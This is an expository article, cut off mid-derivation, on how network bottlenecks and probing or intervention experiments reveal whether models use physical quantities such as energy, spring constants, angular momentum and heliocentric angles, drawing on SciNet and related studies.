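# Network structures that force a model to use physical variables we can recover

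## What it means for a network's structure to guarantee that a quantity is used

A neural network is a function built from many small units arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result, called an activation, to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the network's final outputs match known examples. Researchers have trained networks on the motion of pendulums, springs, planets and fluids, then searched the activations for physical quantities such as energy, force or angular momentum, and have quite often found them.

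A physical quantity may be recoverable from a network's activations even if the network's predictions don't depend on it. Researchers can try to find out whether the predictions depend on it by experimenting on the trained network. They can also build the network so that every prediction has to pass through a few numbers, and then check what those numbers represent.

### Decodable and used

Researchers usually search for a quantity in a finished network with a probe, a small model they train to read the quantity from the network's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines this formally. Let $f$ be the original network and $f_l(x)$ its activations at layer $l$ for the input $x$. The probe $g$ learns to map $f_l(x)$ to the quantity while $f$ stays frozen. If $g$ does well on fresh inputs, the quantity is decodable from layer $l$. For a continuous quantity, the common score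 is $R^2$, the share of the quantity's variance that the readout accounts for, where 1 is a perfect readout and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

This procedure uses only $g$ and the layers up to $l$. It does not use the later layers, which turn the activations into an output.

A probe can recover a quantity from a network even if the network doesn't use it to compute its output. For example, a small network could take a ball's height $a$ and a number $c$ for its colour, and be required to output $3a$. It has two hidden units, $h_1 = a$ and $h_2 = c$, and its output is $y = 3h_1 + 0 \cdot h_2$. A probe on the hidden layer recovers the colour perfectly, but changing $h_2$ has no effect on $y$.

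Real networks can also encode information they don't use. Training starts from random weights, and random mixtures of the input preserve a good deal of information about it. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes extracted significant information from randomised networks. He also describes how Ravichander and colleagues built training sets in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so that it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the resulting networks.

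Setting $h_2$ to 17 is an intervention, a deliberate change to internal activations made to see what happens to the output. We count a quantity as used when changing its internal value changes the output in the way a change in that quantity should. We require this specific effect because a large enough change to almost any part of a network will alter the output somehow.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe two standard interventions. Removal takes the direction $w$ along which a probe reads the quantity and deletes that component from the activations $h$:

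$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w .$$

Patching replaces the component with the one that the network computed for a different input. If removing the information damages the output, the information was contributing to it, unless the removal also affected something else, as it may in practice. If removing it changes nothing, the network may still use the information, because a copy may survive elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues point out. Suppose two hidden units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, both hold a positive height $a$, and the output is $3\max(h_1, h_2)$. Zeroing either unit alone has no effect, although the output depends only on $a$.

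Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, ran this test on a physical quantity. They trained a network to predict a pendulum's next state from its present state, and found that a linear probe recovered the energy with an $R^2$ of 1.00. Then they took pairs of states, replaced the energy component of one state's activations with the other's, and ran the remaining layers. If the network used energy, the change in its prediction should have tracked the difference in energy between the two states. The correlation was −0.01, and the edit had less effect than an edit along a random direction. The network has no need to use the energy, because the present angle and angular velocity already determine the next ones.

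Liao and Cao then read out the pendulum's turning point, which is equivalent to its energy, from the same frozen activations, and this time the correlation was +0.97. They conclude that the training objective decides whether a network uses a conserved quantity. That seems a little strong for this comparison, which changed the readout but left the original predictor as it was. The experiment does establish that the same activations can feed one computation that ignores the energy direction and another that relies on it, so the probe's score could not be used to distinguish the two. They also acknowledge that overwriting a single direction can miss redundant copies, though the null result held when they overwrote subspaces of up to 16 dimensions.

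A network can also use a quantity that probes barely recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tests vision transformers, which keep a separate vector for each patch of an image, on a counting task. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes read the count easily from the vectors at the objects' positions, but patching those vectors no longer affected the answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes a similar problem in neuroscience, where researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise what they see.

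Models can still use the quantities that probes decode. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) tested three video diffusion models, which generate a clip by gradually removing noise, on clips of a ball rolling left or right. The experimenters took the direction of motion that a probe had found, picked clips in which the ball rolled left, and pushed the activations toward "right" early in the generation. This could reverse the ball in all three models. The models therefore used the decoded direction, but it took an intervention to find that out.

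### What a bottleneck changes

Now suppose that the designer settles part of the question in advance. Iten, Metger and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, modelled their design on a physicist who looks at some data, writes down a few parameters, throws the data away and answers questions from the parameters alone. An encoder $E$ compresses the observations $x$ into a few numbers $z$, the latents. A decoder $D$ receives $z$ and a question $q$ (say, "where will the particle be at time $t$?") and produces the answer:

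$$z = E(x), \qquad y = D(z, q).$$

A bottleneck is a layer that the designer keeps small or simple and that all information of a given kind must pass through to reach the output. Here the layer $z$ is a bottleneck for all information about the observations.

The guarantee follows from the two equations and needs no experiment. The observations affect the output only through $z$, so if two sets of observations produce the same $z$, the network gives them the same answer to every question, however different they are otherwise. The encoder's hidden layers may still contain unused copies, but we can ignore them because anything in those layers can affect the answer only through $z$. We therefore have to search only two or three activations instead of hundreds.

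This guarantee holds only if information cannot bypass the bottleneck. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes designs in which the final predictor receives both the bottleneck's values and a second, unconstrained representation of the input. Designers add the second representation mostly for accuracy, but it lets information bypass the bottleneck, which removes the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only the kind of information that the designer routed through the bottleneck. In the design of Iten and colleagues, the decoder receives the question directly, including the time $t$, so we should not expect to find $t$ among the latents.

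A smaller limitation is that the guarantee applies only to the layer as a whole. The decoder's output may not depend on every latent, just as the toy network's output did not depend on $h_2$, so a latent inside the bottleneck can be decodable but unused. Keeping the layer small discourages this because an unused latent wastes limited capacity, and a training penalty on the information in the latents discourages it further, but the network's structure alone does not rule it out.

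### Three claims that are easy to run together

When someone reports that a bottleneck "learned" a physical variable, the report may mean any of the following:

1. Everything passes through this layer.
2. The layer holds the physical variables up to an invertible map, meaning that one can compute the variables from the layer's values and the layer's values from the variables.
3. Single units hold single variables.

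The network's structure alone guarantees claim 1, but claim 2 depends on the task as well. Suppose the network answers every question correctly, and the questions are varied enough that any two physical states differ in at least one answer. Two states with the same $z$ would get the same answers, so different states must have different values of $z$, and the state can be recovered from the latents. Claim 2 also requires that $z$ hold nothing else, such as measurement noise or the colour of the ball. A small latent layer encourages this but doesn't strictly enforce it. Iten and colleagues note that one real number could in principle store unlimited information, which is why their theory requires a smooth decoder.

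Even then, the layer may not hold the quantity the physicist hoped for, at least in a recognisable form. When Liao and Cao gave a network a bottleneck of two units, a linear probe for energy scored an $R^2$ of about 0.003, and they concluded that the two units stored the state. A pendulum's state, its angle and velocity, determines its energy, but not linearly. The energy is the same whether the pendulum swings left or right, so it rises with the angle on one side and falls on the other, and a linear readout of angle and velocity captures almost none of its variation. The bottleneck carried what the prediction needed, but the reader still has to compute the energy from it.

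Structure gives even less support for claim 3, and the evidence comes from networks whose designers tried to impose it. In a concept bottleneck model, each unit in the middle layer is trained to predict a human-labelled concept, such as "black wings", and a final stage identifies the bird species from those units. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) states that the output depends on the input only through the predicted concepts, which is claim 1. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that the training only requires each unit to be *sufficient* for its concept. The "black wings" unit can therefore carry other information too, and in the worst case it could encode the entire input and still meet the requirement. The paper proposes an extra penalty on any information a unit holds beyond its own concept.

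Espinosa Zarlenga replies that some of this leakage is benign, and even necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete, because the model would otherwise lack information that the task requires. This defence is reasonable for a bird classifier, but it helps little if someone wants to read a law of motion off the units, because that depends on knowing what the units mean. The problem is harder still for most physics networks, because nobody labels their latents.

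### A particle at constant speed

The simplest physical example illustrates all three claims. A particle starts at $x_0$ and moves along a line at constant velocity $v$, so its position at time $t$ is $x_0 + vt$. An encoder takes the first few moments of the motion as input and outputs two latents. The decoder receives the latents and a time $t$, and must output the particle's position at that time.

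The textbook code is $z = (x_0, v)$, and the decoder computes $z_1 + z_2 t$. But take instead

$$z = (a, b) = (x_0 + v,\; x_0 - v).$$

(Here $v$ stands for the distance covered in one unit of time.) Since $x_0 = (a+b)/2$ and $v = (a-b)/2$, the decoder can compute

$$\frac{a+b}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}\,t .$$

With $x_0 = 2$ and $v = 3$, the textbook code is $(2, 3)$ and the other code is $(a, b) = (5, -1)$. At $t = 4$, both give a position of $2 + 3 \cdot 4 = 14$. They agree for every particle and every time, so no amount of position data will favour one over the other. The second code also has a physical meaning, since $a$ is where the particle will be one time unit after the start and $b$ is where it would have been one time unit before.

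Many other codes also satisfy claims 1 and 2, including any invertible linear mixture of $x_0$ and $v$. So does a curved code such as $(x_0,\, v + x_0^2)$, from which the decoder recovers $v$ by subtracting the square of the first latent. Of the codes mentioned, only the textbook one satisfies claim 3.

The two codes respond differently to interventions. Under the textbook code, raising the second latent by 1 moves the predicted position at time $t$ by exactly $t$, as one extra unit of velocity should. Under the mixed code, raising $a$ by 1 moves the prediction by $(1+t)/2$, because the edit adds half a unit each of starting position and velocity. Adding one unit of velocity alone requires raising $a$ by 1 and lowering $b$ by 1. So the network uses velocity under both codes, but an experimenter who edits one latent at a time could isolate its effect only under the textbook code.

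If the decoder only has to give the position at $t = 1$, however, a single latent holding $x_0 + v$ is enough. The network can be perfectly accurate, with everything passing through the bottleneck, so claim 1 holds. But claim 2 fails, because a slow particle that started ahead can have the same code as a fast one that started behind, and nobody can recover the velocity from that code. If the decoder has to give the position at two different times, the network needs a second latent again.

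The choice among equivalent codes therefore has to come from something besides the prediction error. Physics experiments have used four kinds of constraint, alone or in combination:

- **Few units.** Iten and colleagues gave their network, SciNet, only a handful of latents, which leaves little room for anything that the questions do not require.
- **A simple update rule.** In a variant for quantities that change over time, they allowed the latents to change only by the addition of a learned constant at each step, which excludes every code that would have to move in a more complicated way.
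- **Summed low-dimensional messages.** Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, used graph networks, which compute a vector called a message for each pair of bodies and add up the messages at the receiving body, so that whatever its predicted acceleration owes to the other bodies passes through one sum, which they kept short or pushed toward few active components.
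- **A scalar that is differentiated.** Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, built a network that turns positions and momenta into one energy-like number, and took the predicted motion from that number's derivatives.

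## Narrow latent layers that came to hold spring constants, damping and angular momentum

Limiting a network to a few latents is the simplest of these constraints. Iten and colleagues tried it on simulated systems whose textbook variables they already knew: a damped oscillator, a collision between two particles, and one or two quantum bits. (In a further experiment, on the positions of the Sun and Mars, they also restricted how the latents change over time.)

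### From fifty positions to an answer

The oscillator is the easiest case to follow. Iten and colleagues call it a damped pendulum, although the equation they simulated is that of a mass on a spring with friction:

$$m\ddot x = -\kappa x - b\dot x .$$

The spring constant $\kappa$ sets how hard the spring pulls back, and the damping factor $b$ sets how quickly friction kills the motion. Every run had a mass of 1 kg and an initial amplitude $A_0$ of 1 m. Only $\kappa$ (between 5 and 10 kg/s²) and $b$ (between 0.5 and 1 kg/s) varied from run to run. The solution is

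$$x(t) = A_0\, e^{-bt/2m}\cos(\omega t), \qquad \omega = \sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{m}}\,\sqrt{1-\frac{b^2}{4m\kappa}} .$$

SciNet handles one run as follows:

1. The observation is a list of 50 positions, evenly spaced over the first five seconds.
2. The encoder, with hidden layers of 500 and 100 units, turns the list into a mean $\mu_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$ for each of three latents.
3. The network draws a value for each latent at random from the normal distribution with that mean and spread.
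4. The decoder, with two hidden layers of 100 units, receives the three values and a question, which is a time between 0 and 10 seconds.
5. The decoder outputs one number, its prediction of the position at that time.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to bring the predicted position closer to the correct one, using 95,000 examples that don't include the values of $\kappa$ and $b$. SciNet's latents only need to hold the information required to answer the questions, whereas an ordinary autoencoder has to reconstruct its whole input.

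### What the training cost does to a spare latent

The cost comes from the β-variational autoencoder, or β-VAE, an autoencoder with random latents and an adjustable penalty on them. Written for SciNet, with the additive constant filled in, it is

$$C = \|a - a_{\text{corr}}\|^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i\left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - \log \sigma_i^2 - 1\right),$$

where $a$ is the decoder's answer and $a_{\text{corr}}$ the correct one. The second part is $\beta$ times a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it measures how far the latents are from independent normal variables with mean 0 and spread 1.

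If a latent has mean 0 and spread 1 for every observation, its KL term is $0 + 1 - 0 - 1 = 0$. It adds nothing to the loss, but it is pure noise and gives the decoder no information. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) describes such a latent as a channel with zero capacity. A latent with a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.1 has a KL divergence of $\tfrac12(1 + 0.01 + 4.61 - 1) \approx 2.3$, which adds 0.0023 to the loss at the value of $\beta$ used for the pendulum, $10^{-3}$. If that latent lets the decoder distinguish stiff springs from soft ones, the prediction error falls by more than this penalty. A spare latent cannot reduce the error any further, so training pushes it toward pure noise.

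A rough way to count a system's variables is to start with too many latents and see how many stay active. *Physics-informed Discovery of State Variables in Second-Order and Hamiltonian Systems* (2024) does this for several pendulum systems and treats a latent as inactive if its variance falls below 0.01.

However, the count can be too low. *Tackling Over-pruning in Variational Autoencoders* (2017) reports that only 30 of 50 latents stayed active in a network trained on images of handwritten digits. Latents tend to collapse early in training, when the decoder is still poor and the easiest way to reduce the loss is to reduce the KL term, and they almost never recover. In a small example in *Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), a penalty with $\beta = 5$ removed a real component of the data even though training started from the correct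 model. An inactive latent is therefore good evidence that a variable is unnecessary only if the remaining latents give accurate answers.

Iten and colleagues had a second reason for the KL term, which is that they wanted different physical parameters to end up in different latents. Let $p(z)$ be the distribution of the latents over the whole training set, $p(z_i)$ that of a single latent, and $h(z)$ the standard normal target. Then

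$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big[p(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_i p(z_i)\Big] \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(z)\,\|\,h(z)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(z|x)\,\|\,h(z)\big].$$

The left side of the inequality is zero exactly when the latents are statistically independent, and the cost penalises the right side. Reducing the penalty therefore lowers the upper bound on how dependent the latents can be. The inequality doesn't guarantee that independent latents are physical variables, and there are general impossibility results on this point. How the experimenter samples the data also matters. Iten and colleagues state that their latents matched the textbook variables under the assumption of uncorrelated sampling. If every stiff spring in the training set had also been heavily damped, the penalty would not have favoured separating stiffness from damping.

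### The smallest number of latents that can work

Iten and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of latents, using a definition of the dimension of a data set. The dimension is at least $n$ if there is a smooth $n$-dimensional family of observations and a finite list of questions $q_1, \dots, q_k$ such that the observation smoothly determines the correct answers and the answers smoothly determine the observation. The data for the particle at constant speed have dimension at least 2, because its positions at two different times determine both $x_0$ and $v$.

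A smooth decoder needs at least $n$ latents to answer every question correctly when the data have dimension at least $n$ (their Proposition 2).

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that $m$ latents are enough, with $m < n$. Fix the $k$ questions and collect the decoder's answers to all of them in one function of the latents $r$:

$$\tilde D(r) = \big(D(r, q_1), \dots, D(r, q_k)\big).$$

The decoder maps an $m$-dimensional space smoothly to lists of answers. For it to always be right, its outputs must include every correct list, and those lists fill an $n$-dimensional surface. But if $m < n$, Sard's theorem implies that the outputs cover only a set of measure zero in that surface, just as a smooth curve drawn on a sheet of paper has no area. The decoder therefore misses almost all of the correct lists.

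The result is false without smoothness. An encoder can pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits, so that 0.52 and 0.73 become 0.5723, and a decoder can recover them by reading alternate digits. Requiring the decoder to be continuous would not be enough, because some continuous curves pass through every point of a square, though none of these curves is smooth.

The proposition applies only to exact answers, so one latent could in principle give approximately correct answers about a two-parameter system. A smooth curve can zigzag so tightly across the sheet of paper that it passes close to every point. The random draw in step 3 makes this harder, because the curve would have to be very long, and a small amount of noise in the latent would then change the answer a lot.

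Proposition 2 limits only the number of latents. It doesn't determine which of their equivalent mixtures the network learns, so it doesn't justify calling one latent "the spring constant". Iten and colleagues relied on plots to justify that label.

### The pendulum result

After training, SciNet predicted the pendulum's position with a root mean square error below 2% of the amplitude. Iten and colleagues then varied the spring constant $\kappa$ and the damping factor $b$ in the simulator and plotted the activation of each latent. One latent was nearly linear in $b$ and almost independent of $\kappa$, another was nearly linear in $\kappa$ and independent of $b$, and the third stayed close to zero.

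One of the three latents is constant, so the other two carry everything the decoder needs to know about the run. Stiffness and damping both affect the motion, and the model predicts that motion accurately, so the two latents must together determine both. The plots are needed only to support the claim that one of these latents holds stiffness and the other damping.

A narrow layer doesn't automatically produce that separation. *The Physics of Machine Learning* (2021) warns that training a plain autoencoder with two latents on a harmonic oscillator will not generally produce a latent that we can identify with the mass or the spring constant, and suggests adding a penalty on correlated latents. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) points out that plotting latents against guessed parameters works only if the latents already separate those parameters. The experimenter also has to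 guess the right parameters.

### Spring constant or frequency?

Iten and colleagues describe the result in two ways. In their main text, the latents hold "frequency and damping factor", while in the appendix they hold $\kappa$ and $b$. These are different claims, because the frequency $\omega$ depends on the damping as well as on the spring. With a mass of 1 kg, however, the values at the corners of the sampled range are:

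| $\kappa$ (kg/s²) | $b$ (kg/s) | $\sqrt{\kappa/m}$ (1/s) | $\omega$ (1/s) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.236 | 2.222 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 1 | 2.236 | 2.179 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 3.162 | 3.152 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 1 | 3.162 | 3.122 | 1.3% |

The frequency stays within about 2.5% of the square root of the spring constant. If a latent held the frequency exactly, doubling the damping $b$ would move it by less than 5% of its total range, so on a plot it would look almost independent of $b$.

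We can't tell from the shape of the plot whether the latent is linear in $\kappa$ or in $\omega$, because it would look nearly linear in $\kappa$ in either case. A latent linear in $\omega$ would follow the square root of $\kappa$, and between 5 and 10 a linear fit accounts for about 99.8% of the square root's variance.

In this range, a change in $\kappa$ and the corresponding change in $\omega$ produce almost the same motion, so editing the latent and watching the decoder's output would not show which of the two it holds. With stronger damping, such as $b = 3$ at $\kappa = 5$, the frequency falls to 1.66, about 26% below $\sqrt{\kappa/m}$. A network trained on such data would have to give noticeably different plots depending on whether the latent held the spring constant or the frequency.

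Iten and colleagues kept the mass constant because the motion depends on $\kappa$ and $m$ only through $\kappa/m$, and on $b$ and $m$ only through $b/m$. If they had varied the mass, no network could have recovered the spring constant from positions alone. The experiment therefore supports the fairly modest conclusion that one latent holds the oscillator's stiffness, in some parametrisation, and another holds its damping, which is still a good result for a network that received only positions and times.

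### One latent for a collision

In the collision experiment, one particle circles the origin at the end of a 1 m rod, and a free particle hits it at the point $(0, 1)$. The encoder receives five time-position pairs for each particle before the collision, with Gaussian noise of 1 cm on the positions. A single latent connects the encoder to the decoder. The question contains five time-position pairs for the free particle after the collision and a prediction time, and the decoder has to locate the rotating particle at that time.

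With both masses equal to 1 kg, the total angular momentum about the origin is

$$J = \omega - v_x ,$$

where $\omega$ is now the rod's angular velocity and $v_x$ is the free particle's horizontal velocity. The collision conserves $J$, so the rod's new angular velocity is $\omega' = J + v'_x$. The decoder can work out $v'_x$ from the question, and the rod always starts from the same place, so $J$ is the only thing that it needs from the observations.

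A run with $\omega = 2$ and $v_x = -1$ has $J = 3$, as does a run with $\omega = 2.5$ and $v_x = -0.5$. If the free particle leaves with $v'_x = -2$, the rod turns at $\omega' = 1$ in both runs, so a network can use the same latent value for both without losing accuracy. A run with a different $J$ needs a different latent value, because the same $v'_x$ then gives a different $\omega'$.

SciNet predicted the rotating particle's position with an error below 4% of the rod's length. Iten and colleagues plotted the latent variable against the total angular momentum and found that it closely followed the momentum.

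This identification is firmer than the one for the pendulum, because there is only one latent, so it cannot be mixed with another, and the decoder needs $J$, or a one-to-one relabelling of its values, to do the task. The KL term contributed nothing because Iten and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero for this experiment.

The experimenters contributed a good deal, though, by choosing a question that includes the free particle's path after the collision and by allowing exactly one latent. If they had asked where the free particle was a second *before* the collision, $J$ would not have been enough. They write that conservation laws "emerge naturally from compressing data and asking questions about joint properties of several systems". This seems right, provided the conserved quantity is a sufficient summary for the question asked.

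### Counting the parameters of a quantum state

For the quantum experiment, Iten and colleagues looked only at how many latents the network needed. A measurement on a qubit (quantum bit), the simplest quantum system, gives one of two outcomes, and the qubit's state determines the probability of each outcome for every possible measurement. A pure state of $n$ qubits is a list of $2^n$ complex numbers, or $2 \cdot 2^n$ real ones. Fixing the overall length removes one real parameter, and ignoring the overall phase, which has no observable effect, removes another. This leaves 2 real parameters for one qubit and 6 for two.

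The encoder received outcome probabilities for a fixed set of randomly chosen reference measurements on an unknown state, 10 for one qubit and 30 for two. The question described another measurement, and the decoder had to predict its outcome probability. Iten and colleagues trained separate networks with 0 to 5 latents for one qubit and 0 to 9 for two. Adding latents reduced the prediction error until there were two for one qubit and six for two qubits. Quantum mechanics gives the same numbers, although the inputs contained only probabilities.

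They trained each network three times and kept the run with the lowest test error. This is a reasonable way to find out what a network can achieve with a given number of latents, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary training run does as well.

They also repeated the experiment with reference measurements drawn from a restricted set, which gave too little information to determine the state. The error then stayed high however many latents the network had. When they loosened the restriction for two qubits, accuracy improved and the network could use more latents. An experimenter could therefore plot error against the number of latents. The number at which the error levels off gives the number of parameters, and the error that remains indicates whether the observations were complete.

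### Angles that wrap around

In the qubit curves, the error for one qubit fell slightly further when the network went from two latents to three, although two parameters describe the state completely.

Iten and colleagues trace this to cyclic variables. The pure states of a qubit can be represented as points on a sphere, each with a latitude $\theta$ and a longitude $\phi$ that runs from 0 to $2\pi$. Longitudes 0 and $2\pi$ are the same line, so an encoder that outputs $\phi$ must jump between values near $2\pi$ and values near 0 there. But the networks used here compute continuous functions and cannot jump. They can only approximate the jump with a very steep slope, and any state that falls on the slope gets a longitude in between. A state at the line might receive the value $\pi$, which belongs to the opposite side of the sphere, and the decoder's answer is then badly wrong.

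Every choice of two coordinates has this problem. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous map from a sphere to a plane sends some pair of opposite points to the same place. Opposite points on the qubit's sphere are states that a suitable measurement can distinguish with certainty. A network with two latents must therefore give the same latent values to at least one such pair. With three latents, it can store the point's position in space.

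This is consistent with Proposition 2, which gives only a minimum and doesn't require the encoder to be continuous. But counting latents can overestimate the number of physical parameters. An angle is one parameter, but a network needs two latents, such as its sine and cosine, to represent it without a jump. The pendulum experiment avoided this problem because every run started at the same phase.

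The proposed remedies rely on knowing the shape of the data. *Unsupervised machine learning for physical concepts* (2022) represents an oscillator with two latents and adds the term $|z_1^2 + z_2^2 - 1|$ to the training loss to keep them on the unit circle. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* describes a more general proposal to detect loops and holes in the data before training and choose the network design accordingly.

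### Whether later networks found the textbook variables

Some of the SciNet group soon studied which variables end up in which latent. In *Operationally meaningful representations of physical systems in neural networks*, Poulsen Nautrup, Metger and colleagues (2020) observe that SciNet separates latents only by statistical independence, which depends on how the data was collected. They point out that if a network stored a particle's mass $m$ and charge $q$ as $m+q$ and $m-q$, answering a question about mass alone would require both numbers.

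Their alternative has one encoder and several decoders, each trained to answer a different kind of question. A filter in front of each decoder controls which latents get through, and the training loss penalizes the amount of information that passes. Mass and charge then end up in separate latents because some decoder needs only the mass. On simulated charged particles, the network separated the parameters that matter for one particle's own motion from those that govern the interaction. The designer still has to decide how to divide the questions among the decoders, but this choice concerns experiments one can perform, so it is easier to defend than relying on how the training data happened to be sampled.

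In *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, Li, Gu and Wu (2024) kept SciNet's encoder, decoder and KL term, and let the latents evolve by a learned differential equation. They trained networks with different numbers of latents and chose the smallest number that did not raise the loss much. For an object moving under gravity, this gave two latents, each a linear combination of the distance $r$ and its rate of change $dr/dt$ to within a relative error of about 1%. For a quantum particle in a random potential, it also gave two latents, which held mixtures of the wave function and its slope.

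So the number of latents matched the textbook, but even with the KL term the individual latents did not correspond to the textbook variables. The fit in the gravity experiment is also a weaker test than it looks. The simulated objects differed only in their initial distance, so at any moment their latents lie along a curve, which a flat plane can fit more easily than a spread-out cloud. Li and colleagues did recover $r$ and $dr/dt$ separately after they assumed that the true equation was second-order, meaning that it determines an acceleration. The same assumption failed to separate the four variables in the harder case of a particle with spin in a magnetic field.

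Tognaccini, Saetta and Iaccarino (2026) ran a more quantitative test in aerodynamics. In *Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders*, they trained plain autoencoders, with no KL term and no question input, on the flow around wings. They fitted linear readouts to the latents and compared repeated trainings instead of relying on plots alone. Their simplest data set came from a linear theory in which the wing's angle to the wind and its curvature determine the pressure along the wing. Four trainings with two latents gave layouts that looked different, but a linear readout recovered both parameters from each layout with an $R^2$ of at least 0.9999. A stretch, shear and rotation also mapped each layout onto the textbook one with an error of at most 0.0032. Each training had therefore learned a different, nearly linear mixture of the same two parameters.

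Tognaccini and colleagues then let only the angle vary, using a nonlinear theory, and gave the autoencoder one latent. The latent followed the lowest pressure on the wing, which changes monotonically but not linearly with the angle. Because the angle and the lowest pressure each determine the other, either would have served the decoder equally well. Principal component analysis, a standard linear compression method, gave the same curve. They attribute the result to the data, because the suction peak at the front of the wing dominates the variation in the pressure field. In the pendulum example too, the scale on which a latent records a parameter may reflect which features of the observations vary most. If so, a straight line on a plot depends on the data set as much as on the network.

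The latents matched the simulation parameters much less closely on simulated turbulent flows that separate from the wing. Two parameters, the wing's angle and thickness, generated the data, and the autoencoder again had two latents. Across four trainings, linear readouts recovered the angle with an $R^2$ of 0.88 to 0.94, but the thickness with only 0.13 to 0.29. They recovered drag, which results from the flow and isn't a simulator setting, with 0.86 to 0.90. Tognaccini and colleagues caution that some of the drag score may come from drag's relation to the angle, and that thickness changes these flows only slightly. The latents may also encode thickness nonlinearly, which a linear readout could miss.

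Researchers who need particular parameters often supply them in training. *Autoencoder-Based Parameter Estimation for Superposed Multi-Component Damped Sinusoidal Signals* (2026) deals with sums of decaying oscillations, which are closely related to the motion of SciNet's pendulum. Because an autoencoder's latents need not coincide with the physical parameters, it trains the encoder directly on their true values. *Adversarial Disentanglement by Backpropagation with Physics-Informed Variational Autoencoder* (2025) similarly treats a damped mass on a spring by building the known formula for undamped motion into the model and supplying noisy measurements of the damping coefficient. In both designs, the researchers assign the parameters to particular latents, which makes the latents easier to read but means that the network has not discovered the parameters itself.

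## Restricting how latents change over time: the heliocentric angles

A spring's stiffness and damping stay the same throughout a run, so SciNet could encode them once and answer every question from the same latents. For variables that change over time, such as a planet's position from week to week, Iten and colleagues also restricted how the latents change. In their experiment on the Sun and Mars, the latents came to hold the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun.

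### A network that can only add a constant

The encoder receives two numbers, the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth in some starting week, measured against the fixed stars. These are the geocentric angles $\theta_S$ and $\theta_M$. The encoder turns them into two latents, $r(t_0)$, and from then on the latents can change in only one way:

$$r(t_{i+1}) = r(t_i) + b .$$

Here $b$ is a pair of numbers that the network learns during training and adds to the latents at every step, whatever the starting week. After each step, the same decoder predicts $\theta_S$ and $\theta_M$ for that week from the current latents. The decoder needs no question input because the question is always the same.

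The training data came from a simulation in which Earth and Mars move around the Sun in circles at constant speed. It produced 3,665 weekly observations, covering the lifetime of Copernicus. Iten and colleagues trained the network on randomly chosen stretches of these observations. The network had to predict 20 weeks ahead at first and 50 weeks ahead later on. Its final error was below 0.4% of a full turn, or about 1.4°.

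They then plotted the starting latents against the heliocentric angles $\phi_E$ and $\phi_M$, the directions of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. Each latent was a linear combination of the two, although the training data contained only angles seen from Earth.

The update rule prevents the encoder from simply copying its input. The latent layer isn't narrow enough to prevent this, because the network has two inputs, two latents and two outputs.

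### Mars in the sky breaks the rule

Let $R_E$ and $R_M$ be the radii of the two orbits and $d$ the distance from Earth to Mars. The line from Earth to Mars is the difference between the two planets' positions:

$$d\,(\cos\theta_M, \sin\theta_M) = R_M(\cos\phi_M, \sin\phi_M) - R_E(\cos\phi_E, \sin\phi_E).$$

The heliocentric angles advance at constant rates, $\omega_E \approx 6.9°$ a week for Earth and $\omega_M \approx 3.7°$ for Mars. Differentiating the equation above gives the rate at which Mars moves across the sky:

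$$\dot\theta_M = \frac{R_E^2\,\omega_E + R_M^2\,\omega_M - R_E R_M(\omega_E+\omega_M)\cos(\phi_M-\phi_E)}{d^2}.$$

This rate depends on where the planets are. With $R_M = 1.52\,R_E$, Mars advances by 4.9° a week when it is on the far side of the Sun. When Earth overtakes it on the inside, it moves *backwards* by 2.5° a week. The backward motion lasts about ten weeks and recurs every 111 weeks or so. Starting from a week in which the two planets line up on the same side of the Sun, the angles in degrees are:

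| Week | $\phi_E$ | $\phi_M$ | $\theta_S$ | $\theta_M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 180 | 0 |
| 4 | 27.6 | 14.7 | 207.6 | −7.5 |
| 8 | 55.2 | 29.3 | 235.2 | −5.6 |
| 12 | 82.8 | 44.0 | 262.8 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 110.4 | 58.7 | 290.4 | 17.7 |

All the columns except the last grow by equal steps. If the second latent were $\theta_M$, no choice of $b$ would work. By symmetry, Mars stands at −17.7° sixteen weeks before the line-up, so it advances by only 35° in the sky over the 32 weeks centred on the line-up. Adding its average rate of 3.7° every week would advance it by 117°. The network can't reach an error of 1.4° that way, so it has to store something else.

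### Only one angle had to be constructed

The table also shows that the Sun's position in the sky, $\theta_S$, is always Earth's heliocentric angle $\phi_E$ plus 180°, because the Sun's direction from Earth is opposite to Earth's direction from the Sun. $\theta_S$ therefore already obeys the update rule, and the encoder could pass it through unchanged.

The encoder did have to construct Mars's heliocentric angle. Comparing the parts of the two orbits' radii that lie at right angles to the line of sight gives $R_M\sin(\phi_M-\theta_M) = R_E\sin(\phi_E-\theta_M)$, and so

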